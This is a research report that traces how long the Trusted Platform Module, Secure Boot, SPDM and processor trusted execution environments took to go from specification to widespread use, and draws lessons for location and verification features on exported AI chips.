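# How Long Hardware Security Features Took to Reach the Installed Base, and What That Implies for AI Chip Governance

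## What the four technologies do and how lead time is counted

A hardware security feature is a function in a chip, or in the low-level software its maker stores on it, that protects secrets or provides evidence of a machine's identity and the software it runs. Personal computers, phones and servers have had such features for years. Legislators and researchers now want related functions in AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, so that a government could check where exported chips have gone and who uses them. If a rule on AI chips depends on a hardware feature, work on the feature must begin before the rule takes effect. Four older types of feature offer evidence of how many years earlier it must begin: the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), Secure Boot, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) and the trusted execution environment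 (TEE).

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but it was not yet law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the department one year from enactment to require a first mechanism, which is limited to "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Software, firmware, hardware and physical measures all qualify. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) mentioned on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, two for the department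 to assess them and up to two more to require them. Because of the one-year deadline, the first mechanism has to rely on what chips already contain, software that makers can add, or inspectors.

AI chip governance features are functions in or attached to an AI chip that help verify or enforce rules on its location, owner or use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two main kinds. Verification lets a chip's user make a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, that another party can check without receiving the data. An operating licence ties the chip to a key that the maker or a regulator renews periodically, so that a smuggled chip eventually stops working. Location checks are a further kind. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a system in which servers at known places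 exchange messages with a chip and physical inspections follow up leads. It concludes that such a system would help enforcement but have significant shortcomings. According to CNAS, many of the parts these features need already exist on commercial chips, but their makers did not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, who may be the owner if the chip was smuggled.

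### The four technologies

A Trusted Platform Module is a small security processor that stores cryptographic keys and records what software a computer started with. Each one carries a unique key burned into the chip, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview*. The recording relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short number that changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. As the computer starts, each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the result, *m*, to the TPM. The TPM then updates a register *R*:

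*R*(new) = H( *R*(old) ‖ *m* )

H is the hash function, and ‖ means one value follows the other. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final number depends on every piece and the order in which they ran. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the specification, says a TPM cannot control the software on a PC; how the record is used depends on other programs. The everyday use is disk encryption in Windows. According to ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, BitLocker encrypts the drive and keeps the key in the TPM, which releases it at start-up and can withhold it if the start-up code has changed. A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read the data.

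Secure Boot also works at start-up and doesn't need a TPM, but it blocks software where the TPM only records it. It is a check in a computer's UEFI firmware (the program that runs first at power-on, successor to the older BIOS) that lets the machine start only software signed by an accepted key. According to Microsoft's guidance for PC makers, the maker stores two lists in the firmware, one of accepted signers and programs and one of revoked ones, and the revoked list wins if a program appears on both. For example, if malware has replaced a laptop's start-up program, the signature no longer matches, so the firmware rejects the altered program and looks for a clean backup copy.

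SPDM deals with the parts inside a machine. A server contains network cards, drives and graphics processors from several makers, and each part runs firmware of its own. SPDM is the standard by which one component authenticates and measures another, and DMTF, an industry standards body, released version 1.0 in 2019. The exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The host and the component agree on a protocol version and on the cryptographic algorithms to use.
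2. The host asks for the component's certificate and checks the chain of signatures back to a root certificate that it trusts.
3. The host sends a random number, which the component signs with its private key. Because the number is fresh, a recording of an old answer will not work.
4. The host asks for measurements, usually hashes of the component's code and settings.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture* (2019) makes only the opening negotiation compulsory in version 1.0. The certificate, challenge and measurement requests are optional, so a part advertised as supporting SPDM 1.0 may not be able to prove its identity. In an ordinary use, a data-centre server checks that a replacement network card is genuine before sending it any traffic.

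A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Ordinarily, the operating system and whoever administers the computer can read the memory of every program it runs. Inside a TEE the processor blocks those reads, and in many designs it also encrypts the protected memory with a key that stays on the chip. Many phones match fingerprints inside a TEE so that apps, and even a compromised operating system, cannot copy the stored print. On rented servers, running a workload inside a TEE so that the host cannot read or alter it is called confidential computing. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model in its devices and does not want customers to copy it. The model is stored on the device in encrypted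 form, and the manufacturer's server sends the key only after the device's protected environment has passed a remote check.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a device gives a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs, which can be checked from elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The attester is the device, which provides evidence such as signed hashes. The verifier compares this evidence with reference values, the hashes that approved software should produce, and sends the result to the relying party, which acts on it. For instance, a bank's server might refuse a transaction with a computer that is not known to be in a good state. Employers also use remote attestation on office laptops, and a Windows service lets a company check whether a machine has Secure Boot and disk encryption on before letting it reach internal files.

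A TPM can supply the evidence for attestation, a TEE can attest to its own contents, and SPDM does a similar job between two components of one machine. Secure Boot alone produces no signed statement, so a remote party learns about it only if something else, often a TPM, reports it. Attestation establishes which software a device runs. It does not show that the software is free of flaws, and Birkholz and colleagues speak of a good state "for some value of 'good'". Attestation also depends on people and organisations outside the device, who must run the verifier, keep the reference values current and turn away devices that fail. A chip can leave the factory with everything it needs for attestation years before anyone does this work.

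### Silicon and firmware

A silicon feature is built into a chip's circuits at the factory. Nobody can add it later, so it spreads only as fast as people buy new chips and discard old ones. Firmware is software stored on a device to start and control it, and the maker can usually replace it after sale with a signed update.

The TPM exists in both forms. It began as a separate chip on the motherboard, but the specification does not require one, and ITPro notes that every processor on Windows 11's supported list can provide the TPM functions in firmware. A firmware TPM runs on the computer's existing processor, so it needs no extra chip and can be deployed years sooner. It still needs a processor with a protected area to run in. More generally, a firmware update can use only the circuits already on the chip.

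Fleet Intelligence, a tool from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, shows how far software alone can reach. It is a program that runs on the server and reports the identity and location of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program works with three generations of GPU, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but its cryptographic attestation covers only the newer two. An operator of Hopper GPUs can therefore use the tool to report where its chips are, but cannot back the report with attestation from the chips themselves. CNAS proposed a similar sequence for export controls, starting with an early operating licence delivered by firmware update, followed by hardware that shows signs of tampering and then hardware that resists it.

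### Six milestones and three shares

Lead time is the time from a feature's first public specification to a stated later milestone. That specification is the first of six milestones.

| Milestone | Reached when |
|---|---|
| First public specification | Anyone can read a document complete enough to build from |
| First product on sale | A customer can buy a device that contains the feature |
| Present in most new devices | More than half of the devices sold in a year have it |
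| Present in most devices in use | More than half of the installed base has it |
| Switched on and relied upon | More than half of the installed base has it on, and some decision depends on it |
| Repairable after a flaw is found | The maker can fix devices that customers already own, and others can tell a fixed device from an unfixed one |

The installed base is all the devices in use at a given moment, not those being sold. The third, fourth and fifth milestones each use a different fraction. Shipped share is the fraction of new devices that have the feature, installed share is the fraction of devices in use that have it, and active share is the fraction of devices in use on which it is switched on and relied upon. Active share can never exceed installed share, and shipped share can be much higher than both.

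Repair does not always come last. A maker may be able to update a firmware feature from the day it goes on sale, but a flaw in fixed circuits may remain until the customer replaces the device. Birkholz and colleagues observe that designers typically make the lowest layer of an attesting device difficult or impossible to modify, because everything above depends on it. This protects the layer from attackers but also makes it the hardest to repair.

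An invented example shows how far apart the shares can be. Suppose ten million networked door locks are in use, each lasts ten years, and makers sell one million replacements a year. In year 0 a standards body publishes a specification for a security chip that lets a building's server check the lock's firmware. Locks with the chip go on sale in year 3 and make up 10% of sales that year, 40% in year 4, 70% in year 5, and 90% from year 6 onwards. The makers ship the chip switched off, and few building managers turn it on and set their servers to reject locks that fail the check. In year 11 the makers send out an update that switches on the chip everywhere, and the servers in all the other buildings also start rejecting locks that fail the check.

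| End of year | Shipped share | Installed share | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% | 1% |
| 6 | 90% | 21% | 3% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 9% |
| 11 | 90% | 66% | 66% |

In year 6 a salesman could truthfully advertise 90%, an auditor walking through buildings would find 21%, and a burglar would need to worry about 3%. "How long did it take?" then has at least four correct answers: three years to the first product, five to most new locks, ten to most locks in use, and eleven until most locks in use have the chip switched on and a server that relies on it. If a researcher finds a flaw in the chip's fixed circuits in year 12, and every lock sold from year 13 has a corrected chip, the sound version will not reach half of all locks until the end of year 17. (How fast real AI chips turn over is a separate calculation.)

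Microsoft's *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* says that most modern PCs have a TPM but that it may be turned off, so the installed share can be higher than the active share. Published counts can also lack a denominator. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs under Fleet Intelligence, but calculating a share also requires the number of such GPUs in use.

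Forecasts, like histories, need an end point. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security for on-chip governance with 18 months to four years of technical effort. That estimate excludes the time needed to replace chips without the new hardware and for regulators to set up verification. The relevant end point depends on the rule. A rule that applies only to newly exported chips requires the feature in chips on sale that year, while a rule that covers every AI chip in a country requires a high installed share, probably well above half, since smugglers would look for chips without it. CNAS also noted that governments could require the features in the most powerful chips without using them straight away, so a state could seek installed share years before deciding whether to switch anything on.

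## The Trusted Platform Module, 1999 to 2026

Five computer companies agreed in October 1999 to define a common security chip for PCs, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Manufacturers put versions 1.1b and 1.2 into hundreds of millions of devices. TPM 2.0, the version Windows 11 requires, came out in 2014 and did not work with software written for the older chips, so adoption had to start over. About seven and a half years later, and 22 years after the original agreement, about half of the office computers in one very large scan had TPM 2.0 and had it switched on.

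### From IBM's chip to version 1.2

In late September 1999, before the industry had a standard for security chips, IBM was about to launch one that encrypted keys and created digital signatures, according to *IBM to built crypto-on-a-chip into all its PCs* (1999), an article from The Register. IBM planned to put the chip in its 300PL desktop and then in the rest of its desktop range. The chipmaker Atmel supplied the processor, according to a press release quoted by Dawson (1999) in *Atmel "security IC"*. The head of IBM's desktop business said she wanted the chip to become an industry standard.

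Two weeks later, on 11 October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard (HP), IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA). They aimed to have a proposed specification by the second half of 2000, according to the press release, which Metzger (1999) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list as *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*. The alliance published version 1.0 on 30 January 2001, as Bekker (2001) reported in *IBM, Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform*. Later accounts, including one by eWeek, date the first TPM to IBM's 1999 machines, but no specification existed that year, so IBM's chip is better seen as a forerunner.

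The alliance's members approved version 1.1 on 31 July 2001, and the specification's change log dates version 1.1b to 22 February 2002 (TCPA, 2002). IBM was the first to use version 1.1 chips, in some ThinkPad laptops, and HP followed with a desktop, according to eWeek's *Trusted Computing Encryption Chip Updated*. By July 2003, Atmel, Infineon and National Semiconductor offered 1.1b chips, and both IBM and HP were selling PCs that complied with the specification, according to slides from the alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group (2003). A compliant PC was therefore on sale within about 16 months of the 1.1b document.

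Trusted Computing Group published version 1.2 on 2 October 2003 (*TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles*, 2003). It let an owner delegate particular functions without giving up control of the whole chip, and added counters that can only go up, which help detect tampering with audit logs. Atmel had announced 1.2 chips by June 2004. Infineon announced its own on 31 May 2005, with samples to follow in July (*Infineon Announces Trusted Platform Module to Enhance PC Security*, 2005). eWeek reported that by the middle of 2005 HP and Gateway were using a Broadcom network chip with a built-in 1.2 TPM. Version 1.2 thus went from specification to product in under two years, much like 1.1b.

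### What slowed the standard

Turning the finished specification into a product was thus fairly quick. It took longer to agree on a design beforehand and to give buyers a reason to want the chip afterward.

Dave Grawrock, who chaired the working group that wrote the TPM specification, recalled in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that at first "we didn't know what we were building". The group wanted a single chip that would protect card payments, detect viruses and sign contracts on any kind of computer. A signature on a contract needs a date, but a TPM has no battery and so cannot keep time while the computer is off. The engineers eventually linked the chip's internal timer to an outside clock through a series of signatures.

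Monty Wiseman, another of the four, called the hardware interfaces his biggest early challenge. The first specification assumed one interface between the TPM and the rest of the PC, but five or six vendors each had a different one. A PC maker that designed a motherboard around one supplier's chip could not simply switch to another's. Wiseman had to negotiate a common set of interfaces among the competing vendors.

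The alliance's rules made agreement harder. Any of its 200 members could postpone or prevent a decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Staying In Control With Trusted Platform Modules*. Wiseman's *TCG Update for ISPAB* (2004) says the alliance was not a formal organisation, lacked transparency and had no intellectual property policy. The lack of a policy matters to a chipmaker that might infringe another member's patent. In April 2003 several of the larger members launched the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) as the alliance's successor and invited the others to join (Fisher 2003, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*). The TCG's board could decide by a two-thirds majority.

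Price and software then held buyers back. An IBM manager told TechNewsWorld (*Computers with Security Chips Poised for Takeoff*) that IBM at first charged $50 for the chip, about twice what it cost to install. By early 2005 the cost was near a dollar and IBM charged nothing. (The $50 launch price conflicts with The Register's 1999 report that buyers would pay no extra.) Asked why adoption had been slow, Roger Kay of the market research firm IDC said that the chip "costs something" and that its software was still primitive. A Gateway executive told eWeek that the software was "cryptic at best" and that difficulty of use, more than cost, would keep consumers and small firms away.

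The first widely distributed use of the TPM came in 2007, when Microsoft included BitLocker disk encryption in Windows Vista. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Replacing Vulnerable Software with Secure Hardware*, only the Ultimate and Enterprise editions had BitLocker. By then, six years had passed since TPM version 1.0, and more than 70 million PCs with TPMs had shipped.

### The dispute over trusted computing

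Critics argued that the chip would serve the interests of film studios, record companies and software makers over those of the computer's owner. Intel had also faced opposition earlier in 1999, when it announced a unique identification number in its Pentium III processors. Civil rights activists attacked the number as an invasion of privacy until Intel turned the feature off, according to IT World Canada. The Register thought that a separate chip would spare IBM the same trouble.

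The concern had a technical basis. A film distributor could use remote attestation to send a film only to PCs running its approved player, and sealing to make the copy unreadable in any other program. A TPM also uses sealing to withhold BitLocker's key if the start-up code has changed. Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, wrote that media and computer companies were planning "to make your computer obey them instead of you". He was responding to a wider plan that included a Microsoft project first called Palladium. Early reports on Palladium said Microsoft would use trusted computing to enforce copy control and fight software piracy.

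TCG and its members replied that copy control was not a goal of the specification, and an IBM manager told TechNewsWorld that the chip was "poorly designed" for it. Wiseman stressed in the slides that the chip can neither reset the PC nor block access to memory. The owner can switch the chip off. According to the 2003 slides, a TPM can create many pseudonymous signing keys, none linked to its permanent key, so that a website can check that it is dealing with a genuine TPM without learning which one.

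Both sides were partly right. A TPM cannot enforce copy control without cooperating software, and TCG's marketing chair, Brian Berger, told eWeek that a TPM alone could not do it. But he conceded that a TPM could form part of such a system, and IBM, a member of the alliance, had promoted that use. On the day the alliance published version 1.0, an IBM architect told Bekker that content providers such as Bloomberg could use the feature to stop customers from redistributing their material.

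It is hard to say how many months the opposition delayed adoption. Grawrock recalled spending a lot of time reassuring companies and governments that distrusted the chip, but when TechNewsWorld asked Kay in 2005 what had slowed adoption, he did not mention privacy or copy control. The opposition's clearest effect was on the design, as TCG promised that owners would have to opt in before the chip's features worked.

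### Why version 2.0 restarted the count

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists revisions of TPM 2.0 published in March and October 2013. TCG announced the specification on 9 April 2014, together with a profile for PCs (Trusted Computing Group, 2014). Version 2.0 is a library of functions from which separate documents, such as the PC profile, select what a particular kind of device needs, so a company building a TPM for PCs needed both the library and the profile. April 2014 is therefore the fairest date for the first public specification as this report defines it, though counting from March 2013 would add 13 months to every interval.

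Version 1.2 required chips to support RSA for encryption and signatures and to use the hash function SHA-1 for their registers. Researchers later found weaknesses in SHA-1, but TCG could not replace it without also changing the formats of the data and commands that relied on it. A SHA-1 result is 20 bytes long, while a stronger replacement such as SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, and there was little room for longer values. Dave Challener, one of the engineers, remembered an evening at a blackboard with Grawrock, packing data into a single RSA encryption until only three bits remained. Version 2.0 leaves the choice of algorithms open, so manufacturers can add a new one without waiting for a revised standard (Practical 365, *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context*, 2022).

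The rules for access to keys also changed. In older versions, according to Challener, almost every kind of object inside the TPM seemed to have its own form of authentication, which made programs hard to write. Version 2.0 has a single method, a policy that can combine passwords, start-up measurements and signatures from other devices, such as a fingerprint reader.

In 2004 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) pledged reasonable efforts to keep future specifications backward compatible, but ten years later, better cryptography required breaking compatibility. As a result, a TPM 2.0 chip cannot run commands written for 1.2. According to TCG, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics sold a TPM that could switch between the two versions, so that PC makers could offer whichever one a customer's software needed.

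The break between TPM 1.2 and 2.0 mattered most in 2021, when Microsoft set the minimum requirements for Windows 11. According to Practical 365, Microsoft first planned to accept TPM 1.2 but then settled on 2.0, so a PC with a working 1.2 chip did not meet the requirement.

New PCs switched to TPM 2.0 much sooner than the installed base did. From 2016, Microsoft endorsed new PCs for Windows only if they included TPM 2.0, so the first products arrived within about two years of the 2014 announcement. Firmware TPMs let some makers leave out the separate chip. This was close to what Kay predicted in 2005, when he expected Intel to build a TPM into its own chipsets.

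### Shipments: forecasts and counts

Most of the well-known shipment figures for the TPM are forecasts or loose totals. The earliest, from Network World's *Trusted PCs*, covers only IBM, which had shipped more than 4 million machines with its security chip since 1999. In early 2005, IDC estimated that makers had shipped 8 million computers with TPMs in 2004 and expected 20 million in 2005. That forecast is often repeated as an actual total. Berger, who was also an executive at a company that sold TPM software, thought the forecast might be too low.

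Kay's study for IDC then predicted more than 250 million units by 2010. In February 2007, after leaving IDC, he repeated the figure, but for client machines shipped in 2010 alone (Prince, *Future of TPM Technology Discussed at RSA Conference*, 2007). TCG later published its own totals, including more than 500 million PCs in *Authentication* (2015).

| Figure | Publisher | What it is |
|---|---|---|
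| Over 4 million IBM machines since 1999 | Network World | Running total for one maker |
| 8 million computers in 2004 | IDC | Estimate for a finished year |
| 20 million computers in 2005 | IDC | Forecast, made early that year |
| Over 250 million units by 2010 | IDC | Forecast, made in 2005 |
| Over 70 million PCs before Vista used the TPM | Trusted Computing Group | Estimated running total |
| Over 200 million in 2008 | Trusted Computing Group | Expectation |
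| "Hundreds of millions" of devices by April 2014 | Trusted Computing Group | Running total, all device types |
| Over 500 million PCs by March 2015 | Trusted Computing Group | Running total, PCs only |

The forecast of 250 million TPMs shipped in 2010 was probably far too high. At that rate, makers would have shipped about 1.25 billion between 2010 and 2014. TCG had an incentive to quote a large number, but it claimed only that the total had passed 500 million. Going from 70 million to 500 million in the eight years after Vista's release means an average of a little over 50 million a year, about a fifth of the forecast. TCG's figure is a minimum and covers only PCs, so the real shortfall may have been smaller.

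None of these figures gives an installed share. They include PCs that owners had already thrown away, and they mix chips of different versions.

### How many PCs in use have TPM 2.0

The best evidence comes from Lansweeper, whose software scans business networks and lists the machines on them. It published its first results in October 2021, on the day Windows 11 began to roll out and less than four months after Microsoft announced the TPM requirement. BetaNews' *Over half of enterprise workstations can't run Windows 11* reports that about half of the workstations passed the TPM test, 19% failed it, and 28% had no TPM or had it switched off. The 19% are presumably mostly PCs with older TPMs, which would have passed if the minimum had been version 1.2. Later figures come from gHacks' *Lansweeper* for 2022, Dochy (2023), in *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?*, and an update under the same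 title by Dochy (2025).

| Lansweeper scan | Windows devices | Passed TPM 2.0 test | No TPM, or TPM off | Running Windows 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | not given | about half | 28% | just released |
| September 2022 | 30 million | 64.57% | 20.77% | 2.61% |
| September 2023 | 33 million | 74.80% | 16.44% | 8.35% |
| September 2025 | over 8 million | not given | not given | 60.1% |

The share that passed rose by about ten percentage points a year, which Dochy attributed to companies replacing old PCs. The timing fits that explanation. At that rate, a feature takes five years to go from none to half of the machines in use, and Microsoft's 2016 rule came five years before the 2021 scan.

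The scans cover one company's business customers, whose computers may differ from home PCs. They also count a computer with its TPM switched off as a failure, so the share that physically contained TPM 2.0 was somewhat higher. Servers were far behind office PCs, and only 2.35% of physical servers in the 2022 scan supported TPM 2.0, according to htxt.co.za. The pace of adoption in office PCs is therefore a poor guide to data centres.

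For later years the main evidence is the share of PCs that run Windows 11, an imperfect proxy for TPM 2.0. It misses Windows 10 computers that have the chip. In September 2023 three-quarters of the scanned workstations had a suitable TPM, but only one in twelve devices ran Windows 11. It also includes some PCs without the chip, because users have found ways around the installer's checks, as Jacobs noted in *Windows 11 hits 72% share as Windows 10 fades*. ITPro's *Microsoft refuses to back down on Windows 11 hardware requirements* reports that Microsoft shows a notice on such machines that they are unsupported. Since the missed machines probably far outnumber those that bypassed the checks, the Windows 11 share is best treated as a minimum for the share of PCs with TPM 2.0.

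Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. A month earlier, Windows 11 was on 60.1% of the business devices in Lansweeper's scan. *Windows 10 is falling behind* (Novyny.LIVE, 2025) reports that StatCounter, a web analytics firm that estimates shares across all Windows desktops, put Windows 11 above 55% at the end of October. The share of PCs with TPM 2.0 was probably much higher. In Lansweeper's scans, the share of workstations that failed the TPM 2.0 test fell from about 47% to 35% and then 25%, a drop of a little over a quarter each year. If that continued, about 87% of business workstations had TPM 2.0 switched on by October 2025, and about 90% will a year later. These estimates extrapolate from only three scans, and home users may well have been slower.

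StatCounter's monthly figures vary too much to settle the matter. TweakTown reported that Windows 11's share fell to 50.7% in December 2025, yet Jacobs gave 72.78% for February 2026. People do not replace a fifth of the world's PCs in two months, and TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share sees dramatic increase in 2026* (2026) cautioned that StatCounter might revise the figure. Later readings suggest that the winter dip was the error. Windows Central's *Windows 11 hits a new PC gaming milestone on Steam* (2026) reported that Windows 11 passed 70% among users of the games service Steam in June 2026, and in October Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) still put it on more than 70% of Windows PCs. So at least about 70% of Windows PCs have TPM 2.0 today, and quite possibly around 90%.

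### Milestones and elapsed years

The table below gives the time to each milestone from the founding of the alliance in October 1999 and, where it applies, from the release of the 2.0 specification with its PC profile in April 2014. Counting from the first public specification in January 2001 would shorten the first column of intervals by 1.3 years.

Two rows involve judgement. No shipment count shows when most new PCs had TPM 2.0, so that row uses the year Microsoft began to require it. The row for "switched on and relied upon" uses the spread of Windows 11, because Microsoft checks for an active TPM, among other things, when deciding whether to offer the automatic upgrade. Requiring that owners rely on the chip for anything else would be a stricter test. Repair has no single date because makers have had to deal with separate flaws, such as ROCA and TPM-Fail, in chips that customers already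 owned.

| Milestone | Date | Years from October 1999 | Years from April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies found the alliance | October 1999 | 0 | – |
| First public specification, version 1.0 | January 2001 | 1.3 | – |
| Version 1.1b specification | February 2002 | 2.4 | – |
| PCs with 1.1b chips on sale | by July 2003 | 3.7 | – |
| Version 1.2 specification | October 2003 | 4.0 | – |
| PCs with 1.2 chips on sale | by mid-2005 | 5.7 | – |
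| Windows uses the TPM (Vista) | 2007 | about 7 | – |
| Version 2.0 specification with PC profile | April 2014 | 14.5 | 0 |
| TPM 2.0 on sale, and required in new Windows PCs | by 2016 | about 17 | about 2 |
| About half of business workstations have TPM 2.0 on | October 2021 | 22.0 | 7.5 |
| Three-quarters of business workstations have it on | September 2023 | 23.9 | 9.4 |
| Windows 11 on most business PCs | by September 2025 | 25.9 | 11.4 |
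| Windows 11 on over 70% of Windows PCs | by October 2026 | 27.0 | 12.5 |

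## Trusted execution environments in processors: from specification to silicon

A PC maker could add a TPM to a motherboard it was already designing, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) needs circuits in the processor itself, because the processor controls which software can read which part of memory. Only the processor's designer can add those circuits, normally in a new generation. Intel, AMD and Arm, whose designs are used in nearly all servers, have each added such circuits since 2013. The first chips with each design came one to four and a half years after its public specification. Full support in Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, took longer, and developers had still not finished it for Arm's design by late 2026. Newer designs did not arrive faster than older ones.

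### Protecting one program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a region inside a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. A payment program, for example, might keep the code that handles its secret keys in an enclave and leave the rest, such as the code that draws the screen, outside. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program asks the operating system to set up an enclave, and the processor hashes the code and data as they go in.
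2. When loading ends, the processor fixes the final hash, which identifies the enclave.
3. The program enters the enclave only at points that its programmer chose in advance. The processor stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory.
4. The hash serves for remote attestation, after which a server can send the enclave a secret, such as the key to a database.

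The programmer has to decide which parts of the program belong in the enclave and rewrite the program accordingly, because code in an enclave cannot call the operating system directly, for example to open a file.

The other designs protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Cloud companies run many of these machines, called guests, on one server, the host, under a controlling program called a hypervisor, which can normally read everything in every guest. With a protected virtual machine, a customer can move existing software to the cloud unchanged and still keep the host from reading it. But the customer has to trust the guest's entire operating system, where a flaw anywhere can expose the data, whereas an enclave may contain only a few thousand lines of code.

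AMD built its version in three steps. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts each guest's memory with a separate key. The host could still read a guest's registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on, whenever it paused the guest. SEV-ES (Encrypted State) encrypts those too. A malicious host could still replace an encrypted page of memory with an old copy without the guest detecting it. SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) adds a table recording which guest owns each page, and the processor checks it before allowing a write. *Confidential Virtualization Host with AMD SEV-SNP*, a plan by the Linux distribution Fedora, lists protection against known weaknesses of SEV and SEV-ES among the benefits.

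Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) put a small software module between the host and its guests. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in a special processor mode and manages the separation between the two, while the hardware encrypts the guests' memory. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) gives a similar job to firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). All of these designs defend mainly against hostile software, and attackers with physical access to the hardware have got around several of them.

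### Six designs and their dates

The Linux columns in the table give the date when mainline, the main version of Linux, added the code. Guest support lets Linux run inside a protected virtual machine. Host support lets a Linux server create and run protected virtual machines. For SGX, host support means running enclaves directly on a server, and guest support means running them inside a virtual machine.

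| Design | Public specification | First chip | First mainstream server chip | General cloud offering | Linux guest | Linux host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | September 2013 | 2015 | April 2021 | 2020 | spring 2021 | December 2020 |
| SEV | April 2016 | June 2017 | June 2017 | late 2020 | November 2017 | early 2018 |
| SEV-ES | February 2017 | by 2019 | by 2019 | – | October 2020 | December 2020 |
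| SEV-SNP | January 2020 | March 2021 | March 2021 | July 2022 | by June 2022 | July 2024 |
| TDX | August 2020 | January 2023 | December 2023 | 2024 | by June 2022 | May 2025 |
| CCA | June 2021 | by November 2025 | by November 2025 | none known | early 2025 | unfinished |

The first row starts from Intel's *Software Guard Extensions Programming Reference* (2013), which described the new instructions to software developers two years before they could buy a chip that supported them. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* dates the first such chip to Skylake, Intel's 2015 processor generation. Mainstream servers got SGX in April 2021, with the third generation of Xeon Scalable, Intel's main server line. Microsoft's cloud had offered SGX a year earlier, on small single-processor servers.

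AMD started with servers, introducing SEV in its first EPYC processors in June 2017 and SEV-SNP in the third generation in March 2021. Google sold the first widely available SEV virtual machines in 2020, and Microsoft followed with SEV-SNP virtual machines in July 2022. The large cloud providers mostly skipped SEV-ES.

The TDX row has two chip dates because Intel released the feature in two stages. According to the Linux blog Portal Linux Ferramentas (2025), TDX came first to selected models of Sapphire Rapids, the Xeon generation launched in January 2023, and became broadly available with Emerald Rapids late that year. A blog is weak evidence for a chip's release history, but its date for broad availability fits Emerald Rapids' launch in December 2023.

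The first server chip to implement CCA appears to be Microsoft's Cobalt 200. Bilgin and Stemen (2025) wrote in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that the chip supports CCA and that the first production servers were already running in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft built the chip around Neoverse CSS V3, a package of Arm processor designs, and Arm quotes Bilgin as saying that Microsoft was the first to implement it. Microsoft rents out Cobalt machines but does not sell the chip, so other companies cannot buy it for their own servers.

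### Why a feature has to wait for a new processor

Designing a server processor takes several years. The designers settle the list of features early, and after this design freeze they rarely add anything large. A change to how the processor controls memory, for example, would force them to redo and retest the circuits around it. Engineers then work out the circuits in detail and test them in simulation. At tape-out, they send the finished layout to a factory, and the first test chips come back some months later. During validation, engineers run real software on the test chips and look for errors the simulation missed. If fixing an error requires a change to the circuits, the factory has to make new masks, the stencils used to print a chip, and the cycle adds several months.

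Bilgin and Stemen report that before Cobalt 200 reached tape-out, Microsoft simulated 140 benchmark tests on 2,800 combinations of settings such as core count, cache size and memory speed, more than 350,000 candidates in all. Microsoft did this even though it had bought much of the design ready-made. *Microsoft Announces New Custom CPU Powered by Arm*, an article first published by All About Circuits, says the Arm package includes CCA and comes already verified, which shortens the time to a finished chip.

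A TEE is part of the processor, so a delay to any other part of the processor also delays the TEE. Intel published the TDX specification in August 2020. In June 2021, it postponed production of Sapphire Rapids, which included TDX, to early 2022 to allow more time for validation, and the chip launched in January 2023. In the two and a half years between specification and launch, Intel's customers could do little with TDX except write software.

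A feature that misses the design freeze has to wait for the next generation. AMD launched its first three generations of EPYC in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Microsoft has released its chips at a similar pace. Cobalt 100 virtual machines became generally available in October 2024, and *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026) announced in November 2026 that Cobalt 200 machines were generally available in 14 regions.

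Suppose a company freezes each design three years before the chip goes on sale and launches a new generation every two years. A feature that is ready a month before the freeze reaches customers three years and one month later. If it is ready a month after the freeze, it has to wait for the next generation and reaches customers four years and eleven months later, so finishing the specification two months later delays the feature's release by two years.

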